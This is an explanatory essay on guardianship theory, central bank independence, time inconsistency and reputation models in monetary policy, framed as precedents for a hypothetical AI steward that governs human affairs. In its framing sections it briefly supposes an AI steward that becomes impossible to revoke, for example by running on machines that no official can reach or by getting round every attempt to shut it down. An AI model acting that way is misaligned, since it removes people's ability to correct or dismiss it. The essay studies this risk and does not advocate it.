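# Central bank independence and time inconsistency as precedents for a credibly restrained AI steward

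## What is a guardian, and when is its restraint credible?

In political theory, a guardian is an unelected body or agent given power to decide for others because it is expected to decide better than they would. Constitutional courts, regulatory agencies and central banks all fit this description to some degree. The argument for their power is that expertise, or freedom from electoral pressure, leads to better decisions.

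Central banks, the public institutions that manage a country's money, are the case economists know best. In many countries the law bars ministers from telling central bankers what interest rate to set, an arrangement called central bank independence. Much of the intellectual support for it comes from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who showed in 1977 that even a government that wants only the public good may be unable to keep its promises. One response was to make someone else responsible for keeping them.

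An AI steward is a hypothetical AI system that governs some or all human affairs for people's benefit. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) uses central banks as one baseline for asking how anyone could hold a superintelligent authority to account. The usefulness of this precedent depends on why central bankers restrain themselves and whether the same reasons would apply to an AI.

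### Rule by those who know better

Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, describes a city ruled by a specially trained class with philosophers at its head. They rule because they know what is good for the city. On Plato's account, most people lack that knowledge and cannot recognise who has it, so they can neither govern well nor choose those who would.

The best-known modern critic of this idea is the American political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl (1989), in *Democracy and its critics*, counts guardianship and anarchism among democracy's adversaries, and gives one chapter to the idea of guardianship and another to its critique. Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture in Santiago, had already applied the critique to a case that favours guardians, the control of nuclear weapons, where decisions are so complex and dangerous that leaving them to experts looks sensible. He argued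 that a true guardian needs moral knowledge (what the public good is), instrumental knowledge (how to bring it about) and virtue (the will to pursue it). He found guardianship in Confucius and in Lenin's vanguard party, and conceded that its abuse by brutal regimes does not refute it, since democratic ideas would fare badly under the same test.

Dahl argued that the hardest nuclear questions are moral ones, such as whether it is permissible to threaten a war that it would be monstrous to fight, or whether a country that has lost its cities should destroy the enemy's. Strategists' training does not equip them to answer these questions better than anyone else, and Dahl suspected that it might blunt their moral sense.

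Guardians would also lack the instrumental knowledge they need, for different reasons. Specialists are laymen outside their own field, and no single science covers everything a ruler must decide. Many technical judgements also rest on hunches about how events usually turn out. When American planners put several warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union did the same and arms control became harder, as critics relying on common sense had predicted. By 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads. Dahl also used an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people chose between two programmes to fight a flu expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the certain 200. When the experimenters described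 the same programmes in different but logically equivalent words, most people preferred the gamble, and the change in wording affected sophisticated respondents as much as naive ones.

On the remaining question, virtue, Dahl distinguished between delegating authority and giving it away permanently. Democracies often delegate authority, and delegates sometimes abuse it, but the people can take it back. Under guardianship, the people have no constitutional way to recover authority, so their only recourse is revolution. Dahl also complained that no twentieth-century regime claiming to be a guardian had found a satisfactory way to identify and train its rulers, or to remove those at the top who turned out badly.

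Much of this argument depends on human failings, so someone who believes in better guardians could hope to answer it. But even under ideal guardians, only the guardians would share in making the laws that everyone lives under. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, ties this loss of self-government to moral responsibility, because people cannot be responsible for decisions they cannot influence. He also claims that democracy develops human capacities more fully than any feasible alternative, though he calls this highly plausible but unproved.

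Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, disputes Dahl's claim that ordinary people are as competent as any elite in matters of moral truth. Shaveko argues that governing takes virtues and skills that some people will inevitably develop further than others, which puts even universal suffrage in question. Shaveko also disputes Dahl's view that an elite that knows the moral truth will not act on it unless the people control it. But unequal skill is a weak answer to that worry, because a ruler may be wiser than the public and still need watching.

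### Who guards the guardians?

The famous question "Who will guard the guards?" comes from a satire about marriage by the Roman poet Juvenal. A husband asks it when friends advise him to lock up his wife and set guards on her. In Plato's earlier *Republic*, Socrates says that guardians must not get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) asked which of these two attitudes is closer to the truth. Juvenal's question raises the problem of an infinite regress, because every guard needs another guard. Hurwicz defined successful enforcement as a situation in which breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them, and he looked for ways to achieve it with a finite number of people.

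Hurwicz found several answers to the question of who guards the guardians. Some enforcement needs no guard, like the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some officials, whom he called "intervenors", have the character to follow the rules and the standing to make others follow them. He thought such people were rare but did exist. Guards can also watch one another in a circle. Ambition may also motivate officials to enforce the rules. He told of senior officials who used a sting operation to break up a bribery ring in an agency, which also advanced their careers.

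Hurwicz stressed elections most among his remedies. If corrupt inspectors have corrupt supervisors who hold elective office, voters can remove the supervisors. The regress stops with the public, whom Hurwicz described as top-level guardians. He offered all this as "casual empiricism", and it shows only that the regress need not be fatal. The electoral remedy also requires that the public be able to remove officials.

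### What a central bank does

A central bank issues a country's currency and acts as banker to the commercial banks. Its main everyday tool is a short-term interest rate. When it raises that rate, borrowing becomes more expensive for households and firms, so they spend less and prices tend to rise more slowly. Cutting the rate has the opposite effect.

Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise. If a typical basket of goods costs 100 this year and 103 next year, inflation is 3 per cent. Expected inflation is the rate people think is coming. It matters because they have to set many prices in advance. A union negotiates next year's wages now, and a lender sets the interest on a loan before knowing what the repayment will buy.

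Suppose a lender hands over 1,000 for a year at 5 per cent, expecting inflation of 2 per cent. If she is right, the 1,050 she gets back will buy about what 1,029 bought at the start. If prices rise by 10 per cent instead, it will buy only what 955 did. She loses and the borrower gains, though both kept to the contract. The largest borrower in a country is often its government, which can therefore gain from unexpected inflation.

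Surprise inflation moves resources from some people to others without a parliamentary vote, which is why Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, calls the power to create money a latent power of taxation. Tucker, a former Deputy Governor of the Bank of England, lists further powers. As lenders of last resort, central banks lend to banks in a panic when nobody else will, so they can help decide who survives. Their choice of collateral and trading partners steers credit towards some borrowers. Central banks that supervise other banks are in effect delegated lawmakers.

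Few unelected officials hold as much power as central bankers. Many also have job security, control over their own instruments and some say over their budget, which largely shields them from day-to-day politics. They could use cheap credit to please a government before an election, or inflation to shrink its debts, but the point of their position is that they should do neither. This is why central banks are the usual example of a powerful body that people trust to hold back.

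### Restraint that happens and restraint that people can expect

Suppose a teacher announces that she won't mark essays handed in after midnight on Friday unless the student has a doctor's note. This is a rule, meaning a policy fixed in advance, which may specify different actions for different circumstances. Discretion means choosing whatever looks best at each moment. If a student brings in a good essay on Monday without a note, a teacher with discretion will probably mark it, because the work is done and refusing it would help nobody.

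Commitment is an arrangement that makes it impossible to break a promise, or leaves the person who made it worse off for breaking it. A teacher who promises not to extend a deadline might have the submission website close at midnight and let only the examinations office reopen it. Or she might announce the deadline to colleagues whose respect she would lose by extending it. Credibility is the degree to which others expect her to keep the promise, so it depends on what her students believe before the deadline.

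A promise can therefore be kept without being credible. If the teacher is strict but new to the school, her students may expect her to be lenient. If a third of them then hand in work late and get no credit, she has kept her promise, but everyone is worse off than if they had believed her. Lenders and unions are in the same position as the students, because they act on the inflation they expect before they know whether they are right. People can also make the opposite error and trust a promise without good reason.

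In an emergency, Rome could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months. In 458 BC, as Rost retells the story, Cincinnatus took the office, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Beyond his example, Romans had some reason to expect the next dictator to step down too, because the term was limited, his peers expected him to go, and clinging to office would damage his reputation and political standing. Such reasons can weaken even while people still remember the good examples.

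Tucker complains that the literature that followed Kydland and Prescott takes for granted that somebody can be relied on to stick to a rule, which assumes away the main difficulty. Calling a central bank independent does not explain why its officials use their freedom as intended. There are three possible explanations. The first is statute, because a law sets the bank's aim and limits what ministers can do to its officials. The second is reputation, because officials would lose something by spoiling their record of keeping promises. The third is revocability, because the legislature can dismiss the officials, rewrite their mandate or take the power back.

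### A steward that nobody can revoke

Revocation differs from an override, which is a legal power to set aside one of a guardian's decisions while leaving the guardian in place. A finance minister who may reverse a single interest-rate decision has an override, while a parliament that can abolish the central bank has the power of revocation.

Nobody above an AI steward can revoke it if no single body has both the legal right and the practical ability to remove it, change its mandate or switch it off. A constitution might give parliament full authority to shut the system down, but parliament would lack the ability if the system ran on machines that no official could reach, or found ways round every attempt. A few engineers who could cut the power in defiance of the law would have the ability but not the right, and would be saboteurs. A whole population doing so would be carrying out the revolution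 that Dahl named as the only recourse against guardians. Rost's test of whether a polity can correct such an authority also has two parts: identifiable human institutions must hold the power to dissolve it, and using that power must not require capabilities beyond theirs.

A guardian is not unrevocable in this sense just because it is hard to revoke. A treaty sets the European Central Bank's mandate, and changing it takes the agreement of every member state, which is slow and perhaps unlikely. But the states have the right to change it, and the bank's officials cannot stop them. An AI steward could start out revocable and become unrevocable with no change in the law, if its abilities grew or if people came to depend on it so heavily that they could no longer run things without it.

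The definition does not depend on how well the steward behaves. The steward might be kind and competent, and Rost notes that a superintelligent system could appear to have the knowledge that Dahl thought no human elite could acquire. That would answer Dahl's objection about expertise, but it would not explain why people who could no longer dismiss the steward should expect it to keep serving them.

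## Why does a well-meaning government break its own promises?

By the mid-1970s many economists wanted to manage the economy with optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics for steering a system that changes over time. At each moment, the planner looks at the current state of the system, predicts the result of each possible action, and picks the best one. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, had set out to show that this method would work in an economy where people form sensible expectations about the future. They found that it gave worse results than it should, but at first thought the problem was minor. Criticism from the economist Christopher Sims helped persuade them that the problem made the whole approach unsound.

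Their argument assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a good outcome, that this agreement doesn't change over time, and that the government wants this outcome and knows how strongly each policy will act and when. Even under these favorable assumptions, if the government always does whatever is best at that moment, people can end up worse off than if it had followed a suitable rule. This can happen because people decide what to do today partly by guessing what the government will do tomorrow, unlike a rocket, whose course today doesn't depend on what its controllers will do tomorrow.

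### The flood plain

Kydland and Prescott's simplest case concerns houses on land that often floods. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but once the houses exist, it is worth protecting them with a levee, an embankment that keeps the river out.

Suppose a house on a floodplain is worth 6 more to its builder than it costs to build. A levee would cost taxpayers 10, and without one, floods would do 15 of damage to the house. The government announces that it will not build a levee. A builder who believed this would stay away, since he would gain 6 and lose 15. But if he builds anyway, the government must choose between spending 10 and allowing 15 of damage, and a government that weighs everyone's losses equally will spend the 10. The builder can foresee this, so he ignores the announcement and builds.

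| Outcome | Builder | Taxpayers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No house | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| House and levee | +6 | −10 | −4 |
| House, no levee | −9 | 0 | −9 |

Once the house is built, only the last two rows are possible, and the government rightly chooses a loss of 4 over a loss of 9. Society is still 4 worse off than if the builder had stayed away.

Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, gives two conditions for this kind of trap. People's present choices must depend on what they expect the government to do, and those choices must affect others. The flood plain meets both conditions, because the builder counts on a levee that taxpayers will pay for. If he had to pay for it himself, he would spend 10 to gain 6, so he would stay away whatever the government announced. Kydland and Prescott mention another remedy, a law against building on the flood plain, which works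 because it stops the builder before there is a house to protect.

### Why a series of good decisions can make a bad plan

Two periods are enough to make the general argument. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for what people do in each period, and g₁ and g₂ for what the government does. The shared social objective, S, depends on all four. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on g₂ as well as on g₁.

When the second period arrives, x₁ and g₁ are in the past. The government adjusts g₂ until a small change would bring no further gain, counting both the direct effect of g₂ and its effect through x₂:

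∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g₂) = 0

A government that chose g₂ at the very beginning, and could bind itself to that choice, would also count the effect on what people do in the first period:

∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g₂) + (∂x₁/∂g₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term is the effect of the expected policy on people's early behaviour, multiplied by the effect of that behaviour on society. On the flood plain, the prospect of a levee attracts builders, and each house costs society more than it is worth. Unless one of the two effects is zero, the plan that was best at the beginning will stop being best once people have acted on it, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

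Kydland and Prescott call the step-by-step policy "consistent" because a government following it never has a reason to change course. In their paper, the consistent policy is usually the worse one. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, use "time-consistent" in almost the opposite sense, for a policy that achieves its long-run goal.

The government in the second period considers everything that will follow from its decision, so short-sightedness isn't the cause. It ignores only how people's expectations of g₂ affected them in the first period, which nobody can change by then. Kydland and Prescott attribute the problem to the lack of any mechanism that would make future policymakers consider how expectations of their decisions affect what people do now.

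A government can break its promises even when its aims stay the same. Chari (1988), in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*, traces this to the fact that the government isn't the only one making decisions. Chari contrasts it with a problem the economist Robert Strotz studied in the 1950s, in which a person abandons a plan because her tastes have changed. Strotz showed that someone whose tastes stay the same has no such reason to abandon her best plan.

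### Patents and savings

Patents create the same temptation, but most people already see why governments should resist it. Once someone has invented a drug, the efficient policy is to let every manufacturer copy it, because the research is already done and a monopoly price shuts out some buyers. A government that decided the question afresh after each invention would never protect any inventor. Kydland and Prescott note that few people would seriously recommend this, because inventors would stop investing. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the cost of monopoly to consumers. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to treat the rest of economic policy the same way, by comparing how well rules work when people know what the rule is.

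Kydland and Prescott thought that governments were overlooking how expected policy affects investment in oil. Some people in the 1970s proposed taxing away the "excessive" profits of oil companies and argued, correctly, that this could not affect investments already made. Kydland and Prescott suspected, without offering data, that companies foresaw such taxes and price controls and were holding back investment in new sources of oil.

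Fischer (1980) studied taxes on capital in *Dynamic inconsistency, cooperation and the benevolent dissembling government*, and Chari presents a simplified version of the case. A government wants only to make its identical citizens as well off as possible. To put numbers on Chari's version, suppose that citizens start with 100 units of a good and can eat it now or store it. Storage turns 100 units into 125. Later they also work for wages. The government then needs 150 units for public spending, and it can tax stored goods and wages. Taxing wages does harm because it discourages work.

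If the government can bind itself in advance, it promises to take 20 per cent of whatever people have stored. This leaves savers with 100 of their 125, so they do no worse by storing than by eating everything at once. Chari assumes that they then store it all. The tax brings in 25, and the government raises the other 125 from wages.

Suppose instead that the government can't bind itself. Once the goods are in store, taxing them can't discourage saving, so a benevolent government would take all 125 and raise only 25 from wages. Citizens foresee this and store nothing, so the government has to raise the full 150 from wages, and everyone is worse off than under the 20 per cent tax.

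"Dissembling" in Fischer's title refers to deception. In this example, citizens would be best off if the government promised to take 20 per cent, they believed it, and it then took everything. They would lose their stored goods but pay far less tax on their work. A kind government therefore has a motive to lie to people for their own good, and people who understand this will not believe it. Tesfatsion (1986) reports in *Time inconsistency of benevolent government* that Fischer found this problem disappears if the government relies only on taxes that don't distort people's choices, such as a fixed sum that everyone owes whatever they do.

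### The inflation game

Kydland and Prescott's best-known example is inflation. If prices rise faster than firms and unions expected when they settled wages, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people, and unemployment falls below the natural rate, the level at which it settles when inflation matches expectations.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, describe the policymaker's problem with a short formula, in which π is actual inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected:

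loss = ½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation. Because π is squared, each extra point does more harm than the one before. The second term is the benefit of surprising people, which is positive only when inflation is higher than they expected. The numbers a and b measure how much each term matters.

The loss is meant to be the public's own, but Barro and Gordon explain that the public can gain from being misled because the economy already has flaws. Income taxes and unemployment benefits lead people to work less than would be best for everyone, so everyone would welcome some extra employment. Surprise inflation also reduces the taxes needed to repay government debt. American public debt was around $1 trillion in 1981, so an extra point of surprise inflation would have been worth about $10 billion to the government, roughly as much as it made from creating money in a year.

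By the time the policymaker acts, people have already formed πᵉ. Raising inflation slightly increases the loss at rate aπ and reduces it at rate b, so the policymaker keeps raising inflation until aπ = b. With a = 1 and b = 4, this gives π = b/a = 4 per cent, whatever people expected. People can do this calculation too, so they expect 4 per cent. Inflation therefore surprises no one and employment does not rise, and the loss is ½ × 4² = 8.

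If the policymaker could bind itself to zero inflation, and people knew it had, π, πᵉ and the loss would all be zero. If people expected zero inflation and the policymaker then delivered 4 per cent, the loss would be 8 − (4 × 4) = −8, which is a gain.

| | Policymaker delivers 0% | Policymaker delivers 4% |
|---|---|---|
| People expect 0% | 0 | −8 |
| People expect 4% | 16 | 8 |

In both rows the loss is 8 lower if the policymaker delivers 4 per cent, so a policymaker with discretion will always deliver it. People know this, which rules out the top row, and the loss ends up at 8 when it could have been 0. Economists call the extra 4 per cent the inflation bias of discretion. Unemployment is at its natural rate with or without it.

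The 16 in the bottom left corner is the loss when a policymaker keeps a promise that nobody believed. Workers have negotiated wages for 4 per cent inflation, so when prices stay flat, labour becomes expensive and unemployment rises. The strict new teacher whose students expected her to be lenient was in the same position. To escape the inflation bias, a policymaker therefore has to get people to expect low inflation as well as deliver it, because delivering it before they expect it raises unemployment.

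The gain of 8 tempts the policymaker in every period, but it is available only if people expect zero inflation even though they know the policymaker would choose 4. If the same people and policymaker interact repeatedly, breaking a promise may lead people to expect higher inflation later. The table leaves out that possibility.

The size of the bias depends on b. If a war or an oil shock raised b to 6, inflation under discretion would be 6 per cent and the loss would be 18. If b were zero, there would be no bias. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon 1981), the temptation arises only because the policymaker aims for unemployment below the natural rate. Someone who doubts that central banks aim for this has good reason to doubt that the model explains actual inflation. The inflation costs the model assumes are shaky too. Barro and Gordon admit in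 their 1983 paper that economists had not explained very convincingly why inflation costs as much as people think.

Another assumption is that people forecast rationally, meaning that on average they are right about inflation. Kydland and Prescott acknowledged that this was open to debate. If people projected past inflation into the future, a planner could use optimal control after all. But their argument holds even if people forecast imperfectly, as long as they have some idea of how policy will respond to events and take that into account.

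### Friedman's case for rules, and this one

Economists had argued for rules long before 1977, mostly because they thought governments knew too little to use discretion well. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, pointed out that governments take time to recognise that the economy needs help and to act, and that their actions take time to work. If these lags are long and vary unpredictably, a stimulus meant for a slump may take effect during the recovery and make the next boom worse. Friedman proposed holding tax rates and spending programmes steady through the business cycle and letting the budget adjust by itself. In a slump, tax receipts would fall, unemployment payments would rise, and the government would create money to cover the deficit. He recommended the plan for its "minimum reliance on uncertain and untested knowledge", and said he might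 not think it the best available if economists understood the causes of fluctuations much better.

Better knowledge would therefore weaken Friedman's argument but not Kydland and Prescott's, because the government in their model already knows what its policies will do and still gets 4 per cent inflation. Friedman did think that if businesses were confident the government could achieve a stable price level, they would act in ways that made its task much easier. But this was confidence in the government's ability. In Kydland and Prescott's model, the public doubts whether the government will still want to keep prices stable once everyone has relied on its promise.

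Kydland and Prescott also showed that policymakers can go wrong by learning from data. They simulated an economy where the government varies an investment tax credit, which cuts the tax bills of firms that invest. Economists estimate how firms have invested in the past, and the government picks the best policy assuming firms will keep behaving the same way. Firms adapt to the new policy, so the economists revise their estimates, the government revises its policy, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the economy did better for the first two rounds, then got worse until it settled into a state decidedly inferior to the one it would have had if the government had left the credit alone. In another, it never settled, and its swings grew with every round. Whenever the process settled, Kydland and Prescott could find a simple rule that did better, usually by a wide margin. They warned that their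 models were far from a tested theory of economic fluctuations.

Because economists did not yet understand the business cycle, Kydland and Prescott recommended steady money growth and constant tax rates for the time being, which is close to Friedman's advice. Lothian and Tavlas (2016) trace how Friedman had moved by then from his 1948 plan to a rule for money growth. Kydland and Prescott went further, saying that policymakers should still follow rules even once economists did understand the business cycle.

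### Rules that allow for circumstances

The teacher's rule on late essays made an exception for a doctor's note, and rules for disaster relief can allow for circumstances too. In Buol and Vaughan's example, a rule could rule out flood relief entirely, or it could pay each victim up to 10 per cent of the damaged property's value before the flood. Under the second rule the government does respond to floods, but it has fixed the response in advance, so nobody can build on a flood plain hoping for more. Friedman's 1948 plan also fixed the response in advance, since the deficit would grow in a slump without anyone deciding that it should.

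In principle, a rule could specify the best response to every situation. But nobody can list every situation beforehand, and the more exceptions a rule contains, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether the government has used one honestly. Barro (1982), in *Inflationary Finance Under Discretion and Rules*, distinguishes fully contingent rules from simple ones, and notes that discretion allows some useful flexibility that policymakers lose under a simple rule. For example, a government that has promised never to pay flood relief cannot pay it even to people who lived beside a river that had rarely flooded.

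Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules in a democracy so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They suggested making the rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, by which time most temptations would have passed. The emergency exception brings back some discretion, because someone has to decide what counts as an emergency.

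Even a strict rule binds a government only as long as the law behind it stands. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* uses bank rescues as an example. Governments want large banks to believe that they will never be bailed out, since banks that expect a rescue take bigger risks. But when the alternative is a collapse of the financial system, legislators will repeal any ban on bailouts. In 2008, in the middle of the crisis, Congress passed a law to fund a rescue.

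### Benevolence and knowledge are not enough

Kydland and Prescott assume a government with the moral knowledge, instrumental knowledge and virtue that Dahl required of a true guardian, but its citizens still have good reason not to believe its promises.

On the flood plain, the government's benevolence is part of the problem. A government that cared nothing for householders would save the 10 and let the flood come. Builders would believe its announcement and stay away, and society would be 4 better off. More knowledge doesn't help either, because a government that could predict flood damage more accurately would make better decisions about levees, and builders would be even surer of getting one. The more reliably a guardian does what is best at each moment, the more easily people can foresee when it will break its word.

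Stokey adds the qualification that the households in these models, though alike, don't share one objective, because each cares about its own position. The builder wants a levee that others will pay for, and each saver would like the others to provide the goods that the government taxes. If citizens all acted as a team, the builder would stay off the flood plain without being told to. A guardian could avoid the problem by governing only people who act this way, but they would need a guardian much less.

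She also thinks that many of the worst policy mistakes came from incompetence or special-interest pressure, which hard-to-change rules can guard against as well. Time inconsistency may therefore explain fewer historical failures than its fame suggests. It matters for the theory of guardianship because it would remain even if someone solved the problems of ignorance and bad faith that worried Dahl.

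So a well-meaning ruler can have its own reasons to want limits on its power. Kydland and Prescott give the example of a country where workers are the majority and could vote to seize the capitalists' wealth. The workers might rationally prefer a constitution that forbids this, because savers who know their wealth is safe will invest more, and the extra investment will raise wages. But once the factories exist, the workers would gain by seizing them, so the constitution protects them from this temptation only if they can't easily amend it.

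## Can reputation alone keep a policymaker to its word?

In the one-period inflation game, a policymaker gains 8 by surprising people who trust it, and the game then ends. A real central bank deals with the same unions and lenders year after year, so Barro and Gordon asked whether the fear of losing people's trust could substitute for a binding rule. Reputation here means the expectations about a policymaker's future conduct that people form from its past conduct, and that the policymaker has reason to protect.

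### One year of distrust

The policymaker first announces an inflation rate. People believe the announcement if last year's inflation matched their expectations. Otherwise, they expect the inflation that discretion produces, which is b/a, or 4 per cent when a = 1 and b = 4.

Suppose the policymaker announces zero inflation but delivers 4 per cent, which brings the gain of 8. The next year people expect 4 per cent, and the policymaker can do no better than deliver it, so the loss is 8 instead of 0. Because inflation has now matched expectations, people believe the announcement again in the third year.

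The punishment comes a year after the gain, and the policymaker cares a little less about next year than about this one. The discount factor, δ, measures how much less. With δ = 0.9, a loss of 8 next year counts as 7.2 today. That is less than the gain of 8, so the policymaker would break the promise. People can work this out too, so they would never have believed in zero inflation.

A less ambitious promise can survive. Call the promised rate p. If people expect p, delivering the discretionary rate b/a brings a gain of

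½a(b/a − p)²

The following year the policymaker suffers the loss from discretion when it could have had the smaller loss from p. Counted today, this costs

δ × ½a[(b/a)² − p²]

The best sustainable promise is the lowest p at which the cost is at least as large as the gain. Setting the two equal and dividing both sides by ½a(b/a − p) leaves b/a − p = δ(b/a + p), so

p = (b/a)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

With b/a = 4 and δ = 0.9, this comes to about 0.21 per cent.

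| Promised inflation | Gain from breaking the promise | Cost of a year's distrust | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.00 | 7.20 | No |
| 0.21% | 7.18 | 7.18 | Just |
| 1% | 4.50 | 6.75 | Yes |
| 2% | 2.00 | 5.40 | Yes |

At 0.21 per cent inflation, the yearly loss is about 0.02, compared with 8 under discretion, so the threat of a single year of distrust removes almost all of the inflation bias. But the result depends heavily on the policymaker's patience, δ. At δ = 0.5 the best sustainable rate is 1.33 per cent, and a policymaker that cares nothing about next year returns to 4 per cent. Barro and Gordon expect δ to fall in wartime, which would be one reason governments at war print so much money.

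### Longer distrust, and too many answers

If people never trusted the policymaker again, one breach would cost 8 in every later year. The present value of this cost is 8(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), or 8δ/(1 − δ). When δ is ½ or more, this is at least as large as the gain of 8, so even a promise of zero inflation holds. The condition does not depend on a or b. Two years of distrust would be enough to keep the promise credible for any policymaker with δ above about 0.62.

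Barro and Gordon compare permanent distrust to capital punishment. In their basic model, the threat of permanent distrust has no drawback, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. They add that inflation depends partly on events the policymaker can't control. If people can't tell whether those events or a broken promise caused high inflation, they will sometimes punish an honest policymaker, so a punishment that eventually ends would probably be better.

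The model doesn't determine how long people will stay distrustful, and Barro and Gordon say they have no satisfactory way to settle it. It also doesn't determine which promise people will hold the policymaker to. If distrust lasts one year, any inflation rate from 0.21 to 4 per cent can be sustained. People could also ignore every announcement and expect 4 per cent for ever, and they would always be right. Barro and Gordon get their answer by assuming that the policymaker announces the best sustainable rate and everyone goes along with it. That requires millions of people to treat the same event as a breach and respond in the same way, without anyone organising them. So the model explains how existing trust could keep inflation low, but not how people would come to trust the policymaker.

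A trusted policymaker can also use its reputation in an emergency. Suppose the benefit of surprise inflation, b, is 2 in calm years and 6 in emergencies, that both are equally likely, and that people set wages before they know which kind of year it will be. The ideal rule is 2 per cent inflation in an emergency and 2 per cent deflation in a calm year, so people expect zero inflation on average. The calm years bring a loss of 6, and some people lose their jobs. The emergencies bring a gain of 10. Holding inflation at zero in calm years would put fewer people out of work in those years, but people would then expect higher inflation on average, and the emergency measure would achieve less. Reputation can't quite sustain the ideal rule. With δ = 0.9 and one year of punishment, the best sustainable version has inflation 0.21 points higher in both kinds of year.

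### What the threat depends on

Reputation can restrain a policymaker only if people can see a breach and respond to it. Responding is easy in the inflation game, because each union protects its own members by asking for wages that allow for 4 per cent inflation. Those wage demands are the only punishment, and nobody has to organise them or ask permission. If a law froze wages, people could still distrust the policymaker but could not punish it.

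The policymaker must also suffer from the response. In the model it does, because it shares the public's loss. An official who wanted only a boom before the next election would not mind the inflation that followed.

Finally, the policymaker must expect to still be in office when the punishment comes. If everyone knows that the game will end in its tenth year, no punishment can follow that year, so the policymaker will choose 4 per cent and people will expect it. Good behaviour in the ninth year can't change what people expect in the tenth, so the policymaker has no reason to behave well in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the promise fails from the start. An uncertain end date only weakens the promise. If the policymaker has a 10 per cent chance of leaving each year and doesn't care what happens after it goes, its δ falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the best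 sustainable inflation rate doubles to 0.42 per cent.

### When people can't see a breach

A central bank has to forecast how much money people will want to hold. If it overestimates that demand and creates too much money, prices rise, just as they would if it had created too much on purpose. Canzoneri (1984), in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information*, studied a central bank whose forecasts the public cannot check, so the public cannot tell an honest mistake from a broken promise.

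People can still discipline such a bank by withdrawing their trust whenever inflation passes some threshold, whatever the cause. If they set the threshold low, they will often punish honest mistakes, but raising it lets the bank get away with some cheating. Even with the best threshold, a bank that always keeps its word will face occasional bouts of distrust and high inflation. People may be quite sure that the bank was honest, but if they let it off, the threat would stop working.

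One remedy is to choose a policy that people can check. Stokey describes a model by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe in which a central bank can either control the growth of money or fix its exchange rate against a foreign currency. Anyone can look up an exchange rate, so people notice a breach at once and never punish by mistake. But inflation abroad then feeds into prices at home. A bank that could bind itself would pick whichever method kept inflation steadier, while a bank that has only its reputation may prefer to fix the exchange rate even if this makes inflation somewhat less steady.

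### Is the policymaker honest or only pretending?

In Barro and Gordon's model, the public knows what the policymaker wants. In 1985 the economists David Backus and John Driffill dropped this assumption. In their model, the policymaker is either "hard-nosed" and always delivers zero inflation, or "wet" and tempted to inflate. The public can't tell which, so it judges by the policymaker's actions. A single year of inflation would prove that the policymaker is wet.

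Suppose the game lasts two years, with the same numbers as before. In the second year a wet policymaker has no reason to protect its reputation and delivers 4 per cent inflation. It does best if people still think it is probably hard-nosed, because they then expect little inflation. So it has a reason to deliver zero in the first year, and with δ = 0.9 it will certainly do so if people start out at least 56 per cent sure that it is hard-nosed. That threshold falls to 31 per cent in a three-year game and half a per cent in a ten-year game. A slight chance that the policymaker is hard-nosed can therefore lead a wet one to deliver zero inflation for years, even though everyone knows when the game will end. The wet policymaker starts to inflate only near the end.

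This solves the problem of the known end date, but it makes a good record harder to interpret. Stokey mentions a model by the economist Christopher Phelan in which a greedy government that is clever and patient can behave like a benevolent one for long periods. In the early years of the ten-year game, both kinds of policymaker act exactly the same way, so people can't tell from a policymaker's behavior which kind it is.

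Doubt also harms a sincere policymaker. If people think there is a 25 per cent chance that it will choose 4 per cent inflation, they expect 1 per cent on average. When it delivers zero, the loss is 4 and unemployment rises. Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, finds that a committed policymaker may have to bear such losses for a long time while people decide whether to believe it.

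### Could a central bank simply decline?

The American economist Bennett McCallum thought all this overstated the problem. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), he argued that economists are wrong to assume that an unconstrained central bank must produce an inflation bias. A bank can choose how strongly to respond to slumps and booms separately from how much inflation to allow on average, so it can respond to every shock and still keep average inflation low, as the policymaker did with its 2 per cent rises and falls.

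*How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?* (McCallum, 1996) explains why a central bank would keep its word without a law or contract to bind it. McCallum accepts that central bankers would like lower unemployment, and guesses that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would have preferred a rate of 4 to 4.5 per cent to one of 5.5 to 6 per cent if it could have had this without inflation. But he argues that thoughtful officials know people will not be wrong about inflation year after year, so they don't try to exploit expectations.

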